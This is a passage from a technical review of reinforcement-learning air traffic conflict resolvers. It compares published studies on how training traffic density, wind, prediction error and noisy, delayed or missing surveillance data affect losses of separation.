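| 40 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.09 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 17.4 | 7.69 | 1.62 |

Without avoidance, the rate per flight hour should be proportional to the traffic. Between 10 and 60 take-offs it rose 5.2-fold for six times the traffic, which is close. (Li and colleagues label the rates as thousandths per flight hour. The strip formula gives about 120 per flight hour at the highest take-off rate, whatever the aircraft's speed, so the label is probably out by a factor of about a thousand. The ratios don't depend on it.)

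At 60 take-offs, the table-based system had more NMACs than no avoidance. Its aircraft flew nearly eight times the direct distance, which at a steady speed would put nearly eight times as many aircraft in the air as direct flights would. The corrected system turned less readily, flew 1.6 times the direct distance and had about a fifth as many NMACs. Its NMAC rate still more than tripled between 40 and 60 take-offs, although the number of flights rose by only 50%.

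This is evidence that learning can help in dense traffic, but it doesn't test transfer, because Li and colleagues do not state how dense the training traffic was. The intruders in training also followed the table-based system, so the network never trained against copies of itself.

### Training at one density and testing at three

Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022) ran a transfer test in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*. In BlueSky, every drone in a 144-square-NM area followed the same learned policy, which was solely responsible for separation, set at 50 metres horizontally and 15 feet vertically. Each second, the policy could turn a drone by up to 15° and change its speed by up to 5 m/s. A second version could also make the drone climb or descend.

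Training used one traffic density and cycled through 16 scenarios for 300 episodes. Each scenario would have produced about 1,000 conflicts if no aircraft had manoeuvred. The tests used new routes, with three route scenarios at each density and three repetitions of each.

| Density | Drones per square NM | Drones airborne | Use | Learned policy's losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 288 | Testing only | Fewer than MVP with heading and speed changes |
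| Medium | 4 | 576 | Training and testing | Similar to MVP |
| High | 6 | 863 | Testing only | Performance deteriorated |

When the learned policy performs worse relative to MVP in the same high-density traffic, the cause is more likely its training or design than the difficulty of the traffic. Training a network at 6 drones per square NM would have settled this, but Ribeiro and colleagues didn't do so.

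They suggest several explanations. The policy observed only the four nearest drones, so at high density it had no information about some of the aircraft it needed to avoid. It had also learned to always turn the same way, which coordinates two drones but may not work with traffic on several sides. And it reacted early to nearby drones that were not yet in conflict. At low density this was an advantage over MVP, which ignores an aircraft until it predicts a breach of separation. At high density there was too little free space to react to every drone, and a manoeuvre that compromises between many intruders may resolve none of the conflicts.

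The learned policy's weakness showed up only in losses of separation, not in conflict counts. Ribeiro and colleagues also calculated a domino effect parameter, which is the number of conflicts with avoidance switched on, minus the number with it off, divided by the number with it off. In the rough model above, it equals k/(1 − k). At high density, the learned policy had slightly fewer conflicts than MVP when limited to heading and speed, and far fewer when it could also change altitude.

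### Dense to sparse, and sparse to dense

Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, tested whether a network would perform better after training in denser traffic than it would later face. Their airspace, simulated in BlueSky, was a cylinder 3 km in radius with 16 layers, each 50 feet thick and reserved for drones flying in roughly the same direction. About 5% of the drones that entered the measured area had to climb or descend to another layer, and the network steered only these. The rest flew straight ahead at 10 m/s and never gave way. The reward consisted only of a penalty of 0.25 points per time step for each loss of separation, defined as coming within 50 metres of a drone in the same layer.

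Groot and colleagues filled the observation's three intruder slots by urgency, putting drones already too close first, then those in conflict, then those with the least time to closest approach. Ribeiro and colleagues had filled theirs by distance.

In the first experiment, each network was tested at the density it was trained at. The networks are compared with a geometric method based on MVP, in which only the drone changing layers manoeuvres to avoid conflicts. The figures are losses of separation per 1,000 layer changes.

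| Drones per square NM, all layers | Drones airborne | Geometric method | Network trained at that density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 206 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 412 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 824 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 150 | 1,237 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 1,649 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| 300 | 2,473 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

Groot and colleagues conclude that the learned method scales better with traffic density than the geometric one. Their results at the two extremes support this, since the network had nearly twice as many losses of separation as the geometric method at a density of 25 and 30% fewer at 300. The trend in between is uneven, with the network ahead at 100 but behind at 200. Nothing about the traffic explains the reversal at 200, so it probably comes from chance differences in how each network's training turned out.

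In the second experiment, the cross-test, three networks trained at 25, 300 and 2,000 drones per square NM were each tested at all six densities in the table. At the highest training density, the cylinder would contain about 16,500 drones. If they were spread evenly over the layers, a drone entering a layer at a random point would have a 25% chance of being within 50 metres of another, compared with 4% at a density of 300 and 0.4% at 25.

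- The network trained at 25 did not scale to denser traffic.
- The networks trained at 300 and 2,000 performed about equally up to 150. Above that, the one trained at 2,000 had fewer losses, even at 300, where its rival was on home ground.
- The network trained at 2,000 also had fewer losses than the geometric method and the networks trained at each test density, except at 25 and 50, where the geometric method was about as good.

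Groot and colleagues plot these cross-test rates without tabulating them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. The plots still show that training in dense traffic transfers to sparse traffic much better than the reverse.

In most of these tests the unfamiliarity term is negative, because the transferred network beat the one trained at the test density. This can only happen if training at the test density was poor. Sparse traffic gives a network little to learn from. The learning curves for 100, 200 and 300 flattened after roughly 20,000 layer changes. At about 5 losses per 1,000 layer changes, that is about 100 losses. A network will meet more while it is still flying badly early in training, but nearly all its experience is of uneventful flight. Dense traffic supplies more losses and near misses, and more encounters with several drones at once.

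As traffic density rose, the network trained at a density of 25 also took longer to climb and descend, apparently because it was waiting for a gap, which works when the layers are nearly empty. The networks trained in denser traffic had fewer conflicts as well as fewer losses of separation, although the reward did not include conflicts.

When the network trained at 2,000 drones per square NM was tested at 25 and 50, its losses of separation were more severe than in denser tests, meaning that the drones came closer together. Groot and colleagues warn that there may be a density below which such a network should not operate. A resolver trained on denser traffic than it will meet in service therefore still needs testing at the lowest density expected.

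The two Delft studies differ in how many drones manoeuvre. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study every drone did, so one evasion could set off others. In the 2024 study by Groot and colleagues, 19 drones in 20 held their course, which removes most of this chain reaction. Groot and colleagues accept that their result covers, in effect, a single decision-maker among moving obstacles and may not hold when every drone reacts.

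### Raising the density during training

Both Delft studies kept the density fixed while a network trained. A curriculum instead starts with easy traffic and adds aircraft as the network improves. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, from September 2025, applies a curriculum to airliners. A single controlled aircraft crosses a 400 km by 400 km square with 12 airways and three flight levels. The intruders fly straight at 800 km/h and never react. A loss of separation is an approach within 10 km at the same level, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is one within 200 metres.

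The policy picks one of 27 commands, each a combination of heading, speed and level change. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with random scores for the commands and refines them in ten steps. This is meant to keep several good options available, since conventional policies tend to settle on one.

The curriculum has 12 stages. Stage k has k routes and 3k intruders, so traffic grows from 3 intruders to 36. The separation minimum also rises, from 4.5 km to 10 km. The network moves up a stage once it succeeds in 90 of its last 100 episodes.

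The tests used 24, 36 and 48 intruders. Only 48 was outside the training range, a third above its maximum. The table shows, for the diffusion policy and a PPO network, the percentage of 1,000 episodes with at least one event.

| Intruders | Against training | LoS, diffusion | LoS, PPO | NMAC, diffusion | NMAC, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Inside the range | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | At the top | 0.7 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
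| 48 | Beyond it | 2.8 | 10.7 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

The diffusion policy was safer than PPO throughout, but its advantage shrank outside the training range. At 36 intruders PPO had 11 times as many episodes with a loss of separation, and at 48 it had fewer than 4 times as many. Going from 36 to 48 intruders on fixed courses should produce about a third more encounters. PPO's count of such episodes rose by about that much, while the diffusion policy's quadrupled, from 7 to 28. Part of the increase may reflect harder traffic, since nobody trained a network at 48 intruders for comparison.

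The same diffusion network did worse at 48 intruders when it was trained on the densest traffic from the start, with losses of separation in 6.4% of episodes and NMACs in 2.9%. That seems to contradict Groot and colleagues, whose best network trained in extreme density from the start. The difference is probably due to the tasks. In their drone study, the controls allowed vertical movement only towards the target layer, so even random actions completed the task and produced useful experience. In the airliner study, the aircraft has to find its waypoint and an NMAC ends the episode, so an untrained network in heavy traffic may rarely get far enough to learn anything else.

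### How far the simulations carry

The studies express density in different units and use different separation minima. One way to compare them is to calculate the share of a flight level that separation circles of radius R, one around each aircraft, would cover. This calculation ignores overlaps and assumes that the aircraft are spread evenly over the levels.

| Study | Trained at | Tested at | Aircraft that manoeuvre |
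|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 0.9% | 0.5% to 1.4% | All |
| Groot and colleagues | 0.4%, 4.3% and 29%, in separate networks | 0.4% to 4.3% | About 1 in 20 |
| *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* | Up to 2.4% | 1.6% to 3.1% | One |

On this scale, Ribeiro and colleagues' "high" density is about the same as 100 drones per square NM in the layered airspace, where Groot and colleagues' network was just starting to beat the geometric method. What counts as high density evidently depends on how many aircraft react. Two of the three studies also went only 50% and 33% beyond their training range. A network clearly failed only on the large jump, from 25 to 300 drones per square NM.

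Chance in training is a larger worry. Neither Delft study reports training the same network several times from different random starts, and repeating the test flights doesn't show how much training runs vary, because the same network flies them all. The starting point seems to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues' policy tended to turn right when it controlled heading and speed, and left when it also controlled altitude, and they attribute such preferences to initialisation. The diffusion study does report five training runs per setting during tuning. At the chosen setting, the average reward had a standard deviation of 8.5, while the policy's lead over PPO on that measure was about 2 points, so the reward ranking could easily reverse. The safety gap is wider, but the study reports no spread between training runs for the comparison with PPO.

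The simulated fleets are also uniform. Both Delft studies gave every drone the performance of a DJI Mavic Pro, and the airliner study's density tests gave every intruder the same speed, whereas real fleets mix faster and slower aircraft. The simulations spread traffic evenly too, but Groot and colleagues expect real drone traffic to form hotspots. A sector's average density can be within the training range while the density above a delivery depot is far outside it.

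The geometric method, MVP, also benefits from perfect prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues gave it a look-ahead of 300 seconds because that worked best in their simulation, and they expect it to do worse when the intruders' positions and future paths are uncertain.

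## Experiments with wind, prediction error and unknown intent

A conflict is a forecast, and it can be wrong even when a resolver has every aircraft's exact position. Real traffic is also harder to predict than the simulated drones in the Delft studies. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (de la Mota, Cerezo-Magaña and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes of prediction error into poor data, human decisions unknown to the forecaster, equipment faults, and weather, mainly wind and thunderstorms. Errors in reported position, the subject of *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (2026), are a separate problem because they make the forecast's starting point wrong.

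### How a forecast position goes wrong

Suppose two airliners fly at 450 knots on tracks that cross at right angles, one eastbound and one northbound. The eastbound aircraft will reach the crossing in ten minutes. According to the forecast, the northbound one will be 8.5 NM past the crossing by then, and the two will come no closer than 6 NM, 1 NM more than the minimum separation.

If the eastbound aircraft has 10 knots more tailwind than forecast, it flies 10 × 10/60 = 1.7 NM further in ten minutes, a third of the 5 NM minimum. The same wind is a crosswind for the northbound aircraft, which hardly slows as it turns its nose slightly into the wind to stay on its route. The closest approach shrinks to 4.9 NM, which is a loss of separation. If the northbound aircraft also has 10 knots more headwind than forecast, it arrives late while the eastbound aircraft arrives early, and they pass 3.8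 NM apart.

Wind does no harm if it is uniform and both aircraft hold a heading and an airspeed instead of a route over the ground. It moves both aircraft equally, so their relative positions stay as forecast. The result of a wind experiment therefore depends on whether the aircraft follow ground tracks and whether the wind varies from place to place.

A crew that cruises 10 knots faster than forecast produces the same 1.7 NM error. Climbs are harder to predict because the climb rate depends on weight and engine settings, which are often not available to ground systems. An aircraft that climbs at 1,500 feet per minute instead of the forecast 2,000 is 1,000 feet below its predicted altitude after two minutes, which equals the entire vertical separation minimum in cruise.

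An unannounced turn is worse than any of these. An aircraft at 450 knots that turns by 30° departs from its straight-line forecast at 3.9 NM per minute, so the error reaches 5 NM in 77 seconds. A 10-knot wind error would take half an hour to produce the same error.

### Errors a policy can correct, and errors in a committed manoeuvre

For a policy that decides every 12 seconds, as Brittain and Wei's does, the 1.7 NM error builds up over fifty decision intervals, by 62 metres in each. Each decision starts from the aircraft's new position, so the policy can react to the error accumulated so far.

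Later corrections must be larger, though. Two aircraft on course to pass 3.8 NM apart are 1.2 NM short of the minimum. By MVP's rule, making up that distance takes a velocity change of 14 knots with five minutes left and 72 knots with one minute left. A resolver that can only change cruise speed may not be able to make the larger change.

A committed manoeuvre includes no later decisions that could correct an error. For example, a tool might propose that an aircraft fly on for three minutes, turn 20° right and rejoin its route at a given point. If wind or a slow response shifts either turning point, the aircraft flies a path that the tool never checked. The controller can still issue a second instruction, but safety then depends on the controller noticing the problem.

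### Ten airliners, steered every five seconds

Badea, Groot and colleagues, in *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2022 at the SESAR Innovation Days, a European conference on air traffic research, tested a policy of the first kind. A single network steers ten airliners with speeds of 400 to 500 knots to random destinations. Every five seconds it can turn each one by up to 22.5° and change its speed by up to a third of the available range. The separation minimum is 5 NM. (Badea and colleagues give the sector's area as 125 to 250 square NM. Flights last about 20 minutes, though, which even at 400 knots is over 130 NM, so these are probably the lengths of its sides.)

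They added three disturbances:

- Position error: at each step, a nearby aircraft's position may be off by up to 500 metres in any direction.
- Wind: each episode has one uniform wind of up to 30 m/s (58 knots) from a random direction.
- Delay: an aircraft may keep flying its previous instruction for up to 3 seconds before it adopts the new one.

Position errors and delays occurred at half of the steps or at all of them. Badea and colleagues trained a separate policy for each setting and tested it in that setting. The table gives the average number of losses of separation per episode, over 100 episodes.

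| Setting, in training and in testing | Losses of separation per episode |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.52 |
| Position error at half the steps, plus wind | 0.48 |
| Position error at every step, plus wind | 0.79 |
| Delay at half the steps | 0.78 |
| Delay at every step | 0.83 |

The small improvement in the second row, 48 events against 52, is well within chance. Badea and colleagues suggest that position errors may make the policy start avoiding earlier, or may break the symmetry of head-on encounters, in which neither aircraft has a better side to turn to. The rises to about 80 are probably real, though Badea and colleagues report no spread between training runs.

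The wind probably contributed little because it was uniform and the policy sets headings and airspeeds. If the simulator moves every aircraft with the same wind, they drift together and their relative motion doesn't change. Badea and colleagues never tested wind without position error, so their results don't isolate the effect of wind.

The delays were also short. In three seconds, an aircraft at 500 knots flies 770 metres on its old instruction, but the simulated aircraft change heading instantly once they respond. An airliner at 450 knots banked at 25° needs about 20 seconds to turn 22.5°, or four of the policy's decision steps. Badea and colleagues acknowledge that instant manoeuvres are unrealistic and say they chose them to find the method's maximum potential. The result of less than one loss of separation per episode under uncertainty is therefore close to a best case, and it still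 means a loss of separation in roughly every other episode with only ten aircraft.

### One manoeuvre, flown with errors

Pham, Tran and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, working with the French civil aviation school ENAC, studied committed manoeuvres in *A Machine Learning Approach for Conflict Resolution in Dense Traffic Scenarios* (2019). They placed the ownship and one aircraft in conflict with it in a circle of 50 NM radius, along with up to 13 others not yet in conflict with the ownship. All the aircraft fly at 400 knots, and the conflicting pair will breach the 5 NM minimum in four to eight minutes unless one of them manoeuvres. Only the ownship does so.

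The network chooses when the ownship leaves its route and where it turns back. It searches for the return point in up to ten steps of up to 5 NM, and repeats the search for turning times 30 seconds apart. After it chooses a manoeuvre, the simulator shifts both turning points at random and scores the resulting path, which the network cannot correct.

The random shift grows with the distance flown. If the ownship is due to fly a distance a before it turns, the actual distance is

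a′ = a + random error of typical size σ·a

and the return point shifts in the same way, in proportion to the length of the leg that leads to it. Pham and colleagues used σ = 0, 2%, 5% and 10%. (They call σ·a the variance, but it only works as a distance if it is the standard deviation.) At 400 knots, an error of 2% of the distance is equivalent to an 8-knot error in speed, much like the wind in the example above, and 10% is equivalent to 40 knots.

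A manoeuvre counts as a success if it scores at least 40 out of 100. Manoeuvres that fail to keep aircraft 5 NM apart score below zero, and the rest lose points for straying from the original path. Some failures may therefore be safe manoeuvres that strayed too far.

| Aircraft in the circle | Success, σ = 0 | Success, σ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99% | about 91% |
| 15 | about 98% | about 81% |

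Errors raised the failure rate from 1% to 9% with two aircraft and from 2% to 19% with fifteen. Extra traffic and errors together added 18 points, twice the sum of their separate effects. Pham and colleagues explain that with few aircraft around, the safe return points form one large region, and a shifted point usually stays inside it. More aircraft break the region into small patches, so the same shift often moves the point outside them.

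Errors also made results less consistent. With two aircraft, the variance of the network's scores was 2.8 times its error-free value at 2% error and five times at 10% error.

The group's 2022 journal paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Path Stretch Vector Resolution in Dense Traffic*, develops the same approach. In dense traffic, the method's success rate was at least 95% under low uncertainty and at least 87% under medium uncertainty, and it beat two baseline algorithms. The paper concludes that uncertainty affects performance more than any other factor, including density, which fits the 2019 figures.

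How much these numbers matter depends on how controllers would use the tool. In the 2019 test, a single manoeuvre has to work without later correction. A tool that proposed a second manoeuvre partway through would probably resolve some of the conflicts that the first one did not. The test better matches a controller who issues one instruction and then turns to other traffic.

### Training with error is not testing beyond it

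The scores from Delft and Singapore measure how much harder errors make conflict resolution for a network trained with them. In the split between difficulty and unfamiliarity, where A is the clean setting and B the disturbed one, these scores are S(A→A) and S(B→B). Neither Badea and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues measured S(A→B), the score of a policy tested with more error than it was trained on.

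The Singapore network also receives σ, the exact size of the errors to come, as the first number in its observation before every decision. In service, somebody would have to estimate σ, and the estimate could be wrong. *Learning Uncertainty Parameters for Assistance in Conflict Resolution* (Degaugue, Guleria and colleagues, 2023) treats such parameters as something to learn. A simple way to test the effect of a wrong estimate would be to keep the network's input at 2% while the simulator applies 10%.

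Badea and colleagues ran one test outside the training conditions, in which they changed traffic density rather than the disturbance. When they ran the undisturbed policy with 20 aircraft instead of 10, losses of separation rose fourteenfold, from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode, compared with the fourfold rise expected from doubling the traffic. A policy that was trained with 20 aircraft and could also change altitude had 1.48 losses per episode. No disturbance in the study increased losses as much as the higher density did, perhaps because every policy had trained with the disturbance it faced.

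A policy trained without errors would probably do worse in wind than the table suggests, because training without errors doesn't teach it to leave a margin. In most of the undisturbed policy's losses of separation, the aircraft were still 4 to 5 NM apart. Many other pairs presumably passed just outside 5 NM, and a small forecasting error would turn some of those into losses of separation.

More recent work has mostly added variety to training. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) trained air taxi policies on random demand and departure times, which also make traffic positions harder to forecast. The policies learned well in every case, but learning was slower and noisier with several random scenarios. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) moved an avoidance system designed for uncertain outcomes from simulation to a full-size Cessna Caravan, though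 a demonstration flight exposes a system only to the real wind on that day.

*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) uses a better design on a simpler task, keeping a single drone on its path. It trains a policy in mean winds of 3 to 12 m/s, then runs it unchanged at 13 to 15 m/s. Its main tests replay identical wind and sensor noise for the learned controller and a conventional one, so any difference in performance comes from the controllers. The tests include no other traffic, so they don't measure how well a policy keeps aircraft apart, but a conflict resolution study could use the same method.

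A test of a learned resolver would also need realistic wind. Weather centres run their forecast model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the forecast is. De la Mota and colleagues use 51 such forecasts to calculate the probability that two cruising aircraft lose separation. The errors in these forecasts are correlated in space and last for many minutes, unlike random offsets drawn every five seconds. Researchers could train a resolver on days when the 51 forecasts nearly agree and test it on days when they don't.

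### Turns that the network cannot foresee

None of these experiments varies how much information a resolver gets about other aircraft's plans. In the Singapore study, the other aircraft fly straight to the edge of the circle, so their paths can be predicted from their current motion. In the Delft study, every aircraft can turn at any step, and each chooses without information about the others' current choices, but any turn appears in the next observation, only five seconds later. The shared policy also strongly favors left turns in imminent conflicts, which helps pairs coordinate.

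Aziz and Wei's layout of random bent routes comes closest to an experiment on unknown intent. The network received no advance information about the bends, and the transformer lost its lead over the baseline. The missing route information may explain that result, or the layout may just have been hard.

Running the same layout with and without the intruders' next waypoints in the observation would separate the two explanations. The difference in losses of separation, which could be large, would show how much knowing the flight plans helps. If an intruder will turn 30° in two minutes, a straight-line forecast five minutes ahead is wrong by nearly 12 NM, and a resolver that has the flight plan can remove this error. But a network trained to rely on flight plans may do worse than one without them when an aircraft deviates from its plan, so a third run would need to include some false plans.

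### Stating the error in advance

In robust optimisation, the designer first states how large the errors can be, and the algorithm then looks for manoeuvres that work for every error within those bounds. *Robust aircraft conflict resolution under trajectory prediction uncertainty* (Dias and Rey, 2020) applies this method to airliners that must stay at least 5 NM apart and can change speed by −6% to +3% and turn by up to 30°.

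Two aircraft 100 NM apart are in conflict when their relative velocity points within 2.9° of the line between them, because sin 2.9° = 5/100. The conflicting velocities form a wedge. With a perfect forecast, the algorithm has to keep a single relative velocity outside the wedge. Dias and Rey let each aircraft's east–west and north–south speeds differ from the forecast by up to a fixed percentage, so the relative velocity can fall anywhere in a box, and the whole box has to stay outside the wedge. The algorithm picks the smallest manoeuvres that achieve this for every pair.

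Dias and Rey generated 100 random scenarios for each traffic level. In each scenario, aircraft start on a circle with a radius of 200 NM and fly roughly towards its centre. In some scenarios, no set of manoeuvres could guarantee separation, and the table shows how many.

| Velocity error covered | 10 aircraft | 20 aircraft | 30 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ±2.5% | 1 | 4 | 100 |
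| ±5% | 1 | 93 | 100 |
| ±7.5% | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| ±10% | 26 | 100 | 100 |

More scenarios have a solution when the guarantee is weaker. Each pair of aircraft has four speed components that can be wrong, two per aircraft, and the designer can choose to guard against fewer than four being at their worst at the same time. In a second set of results for 20 aircraft at ±5%, the number of scenarios without a solution was 0 when guarding against one component, 34 for two, 46 for three and 67 for four. The last figure should match the 93 in the table but doesn't, so the exact count is unreliable.

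In Dias and Rey's random scenarios with 10 aircraft, covering errors of about ±5% raised the average cost of the manoeuvres from 0.00022 to 0.053, a factor of about 240. The cost is a sum of squared changes, so the manoeuvres themselves became about 15 times as large, though they started out tiny. These results do not support the conclusion in their abstract that such errors can be covered without much effect on the cost.

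The approach is demanding partly because it fixes every manoeuvre at the start. An aircraft at 500 knots takes 24 minutes to reach the centre of the circle, by which time a 5% speed error has put it 10 NM off its predicted position. The plan has to leave room for that error in every aircraft. A learned resolver that decides every few seconds only has to correct for the error as it appears, so it may well keep 20 aircraft apart in scenarios where no fixed plan could. Nobody has tested a learned resolver on these scenarios.

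In exchange, unlike the Delft and Singapore networks, the robust method reports when no guaranteed solution exists, so a controller can move an aircraft to another flight level.

However, the guarantee covers only the stated set of errors, and Dias and Rey's set leaves some out. They scale each speed component by a percentage. An aircraft flying due east has a north–south speed of zero, and 5% of zero is zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover a crosswind that pushes it sideways. An aircraft flying north-east is covered in both directions. The set also excludes errors that change along the way, such as an unannounced turn. These omissions are easy to find because the set is written down, whereas finding similar gaps in a trained network requires tests beyond its training range.

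## Experiments with noisy, late and missing surveillance data

Wind and undisclosed turns make a forecast wrong even when it starts from correct positions. In service, the starting positions are also slightly inaccurate and slightly out of date, because the resolver gets them from sensors and radio messages.

### Where the positions come from

Radar measures an aircraft's position from the ground, so its errors do not depend on the aircraft's own navigation. The antenna gives one new position per aircraft each time it rotates. Because the antenna measures a direction, the position error grows with distance. An angular error of a tenth of a degree shifts the position by 130 metres at 40 NM and 320 metres at 100 NM.

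Aircraft using ADS-B or Remote ID report their own positions, usually from satellite navigation (GNSS). ADS-L is the European equivalent for drones and light aircraft.

| Source | New position about every | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| En route radar | 12 seconds | Grows with distance from the antenna |
| Radar near airports | 5 seconds | Same, but over shorter distances |
| ADS-B | Half a second to a second | US rules require 95% of reports to be within 93 metres; most are much better |
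| Remote ID | 1 second | US rules require 95% of reports to be within 30 metres |
| ADS-L | 1 second | Each message states an accuracy class, from under 3 metres to over 0.5 NM |

Radar provides an independent check on what airliners broadcast, but small drones generally have no such check. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, point out that a GPS fault therefore affects both a drone's own position and the positions it receives from its neighbours. In streets between tall buildings, signals that bounce off walls cause errors of 10 to 60 metres. Heading can be measured without satellites, and Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, assume that drones get it from a magnetometer and inertial sensors.

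Many designers of learned resolvers assume that surveillance broadcasts are complete. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) assumes that each drone has its neighbours' identity, location, altitude and speed, because the FAA requires drones to broadcast them. But the requirement doesn't guarantee that nearby drones receive these broadcasts, known as Remote ID. They use the same kind of short-range radio as phones, and their main purpose is to identify drones to people on the ground.

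### Noise

Position errors matter most when they shift an intruder perpendicular to its path relative to the ownship, because each metre of error then changes the predicted miss distance by a metre. Errors along that path mainly change the predicted time of closest approach.

If 95% of reported positions fall within 30 metres of the truth and the errors have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their standard deviation is about 12 metres along each axis, or 17 metres for the relative position of two drones. If the drones are on course to pass 30 metres apart and the minimum separation is 50 metres, about one forecast in eight will wrongly show no conflict.

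How much this matters depends on how long an error lasts. If the errors are independent from one second to the next, the chance of five wrong forecasts in a row is about 1 in 34,000, so the resolver will almost certainly detect the conflict. But an error caused by a reflection off a building can last for many seconds, and the conflict can then stay hidden in one encounter in eight for as long as the error lasts. Simulations with independent noise leave out these lasting errors, so they are an easier test.

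Tests with simulated noise can be too harsh. When a drone's receiver is 20 metres off, the drone and its neighbours all use the same wrong position, so they calculate the same wrong geometry and their manoeuvres still fit together. If a simulator instead adds separate noise to what each drone receives, the drones can disagree about which side to pass on.

Rahman and colleagues tested how noise affects conflict resolution methods that do not use learning. One drone flew at 20 knots and met another flying at 5, 15, 25 or 35 knots, at every angle in one-degree steps, with 500 runs of each combination. Positions were accurate to 30 metres, and the separation minimum was 50 metres. One of the methods, MVP, prevented 98.5% of losses of separation. In the rest, the drones' closest approach averaged 44 metres, so most breaches were shallow.

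Two rules based on velocity obstacles, which find the velocities that would lead to a conflict and choose a velocity outside that set, prevented 98.3% and 96.0%. The better of the two dropped to 94% when the drones flew in similar directions and the intruder flew at 15 knots. Rahman and colleagues suggest that MVP did better because its slightly larger velocity changes leave more margin.

When the two drones' headings differed by only 5°, position errors also largely decided whether MVP moved the drone left or right, because its sideways command averaged almost exactly zero but had a standard deviation of 2.1 knots. These tests included only two drones and no velocity errors. A velocity error of 1 m/s adds 15 metres of error to a 15-second position forecast. *Uncertainty quantification on state-based conflict detection and resolution algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2026) models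 both position and velocity errors.

### Delay

Two aircraft flying straight at each other close at the sum of their speeds. The table shows how much closer they get between a position report and its use, and how that distance compares with the separation minimum.

| Age of the report | Two airliners at 450 knots | Share of 5 NM | Two drones at 20 m/s | Share of 50 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 NM | 5% | 40 metres | 80% |
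| 3 seconds | 0.75 NM | 15% | 120 metres | 240% |
| 12 seconds | 3 NM | 60% | 480 metres | 960% |

A resolver that knows the age of a report can correct for most of this by moving the intruder's position forward along its reported velocity. The correction is exact in straight flight, but if a drone turns 90° just after its report, the corrected position is 85 metres off three seconds later.

Without the correction, delay can defeat MVP's built-in coordination. Suppose one drone flies east and another north, both at 20 m/s and both 100 metres from the point where their paths cross, so they are on a collision course. Each drone has its own current position, but its position for the other is three seconds old and therefore 60 metres too far back.

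Each drone calculates that it will pass in front of the other and miss it by 42 metres. MVP then makes the eastbound drone speed up and turn slightly left, and the northbound drone speed up and turn slightly right. These velocity changes are equal in size and both point north-east, so the drones' relative motion stays the same and they still collide. If the delay is longer than about 3.5 seconds, the predicted miss distance exceeds 50 metres and neither drone detects a conflict.

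Two drones using learned policies that mainly change speed could both speed up to go first. Random noise would sometimes make them choose differently, but equal delays lead both to the same wrong choice.

### Missing messages

If messages arrive once a second and each has a 10% chance of being lost, three in a row will go missing about three times an hour for each intruder. Real losses cluster, because a building that blocks one message usually blocks the next, so long gaps are more common than they would be if losses were independent.

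When an aircraft's messages stop for long enough, the system has to either extrapolate its old track or drop it. If it drops the track, a network that averages over intruders, as attention networks do, averages over the remaining ones and produces the same output as it would if the aircraft weren't there. In a network with input slots for the nearest intruders, the next nearest aircraft takes the vacant slot. Unless the observation includes the age of each track, neither network can distinguish an aircraft that has left from one whose messages have stopped.

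### Two learned policies and MVP under noise

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (2025), Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and Delft University of Technology trained two policies that command a drone's speed and heading, using its own state and those of other drones. They trained one on exact positions and the other with Gaussian noise added to the observed positions, then compared both with MVP.

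The two policies differed little in losses of separation, and learned resolution consistently had fewer losses than MVP. Both policies mostly changed the aircraft's speed and kept its course.

Vlaskin and colleagues also tested a policy trained on clean data in noisy conditions, which Badea and colleagues and Pham and colleagues did not do. This separates the effect of unfamiliar data from the added difficulty of resolving conflicts with noisy data. The effect of unfamiliarity was small: in noisy conditions, the policy trained on exact data scored nearly the same as one trained on noisy data. This is evidence against the general claim that learned resolvers fail as soon as their data differ from training. It also fits the jitter experiments by Guo and colleagues, in which deliberately adding random errors to the inputs improved the score in new sectors.

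The preference for speed changes probably explains part of the result. A drone needs to know where an intruder is to turn away from it, and a 17-metre position error shifts the bearing by about 10° at 100 metres and 19° at 50 metres. Resolving a crossing by speed only requires the drones to settle which goes first. A 17-metre error is less than a second of flight at 20 m/s, so it reverses the order only when the drones would arrive almost together. A mistaken speed change also leaves the drone on its planned path, while a mistaken turn takes it into airspace where it may meet others.

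MVP is more sensitive because it divides the missing distance by the time left. The same 17-metre error changes the result by 1.2 m/s with 15 seconds left and by 3.5 m/s with five seconds left. Noise can also switch MVP on and off when a predicted breach is borderline, but a policy that reacts earlier, like Ribeiro and colleagues', has more time for its errors to average out.

### How far the result reaches

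Preferring speed changes to turns works best in traffic where most paths cross or merge, or where altitude layers separate aircraft flying in opposite directions. Head-on encounters still require a turn, and noise can then affect which way the aircraft turns.

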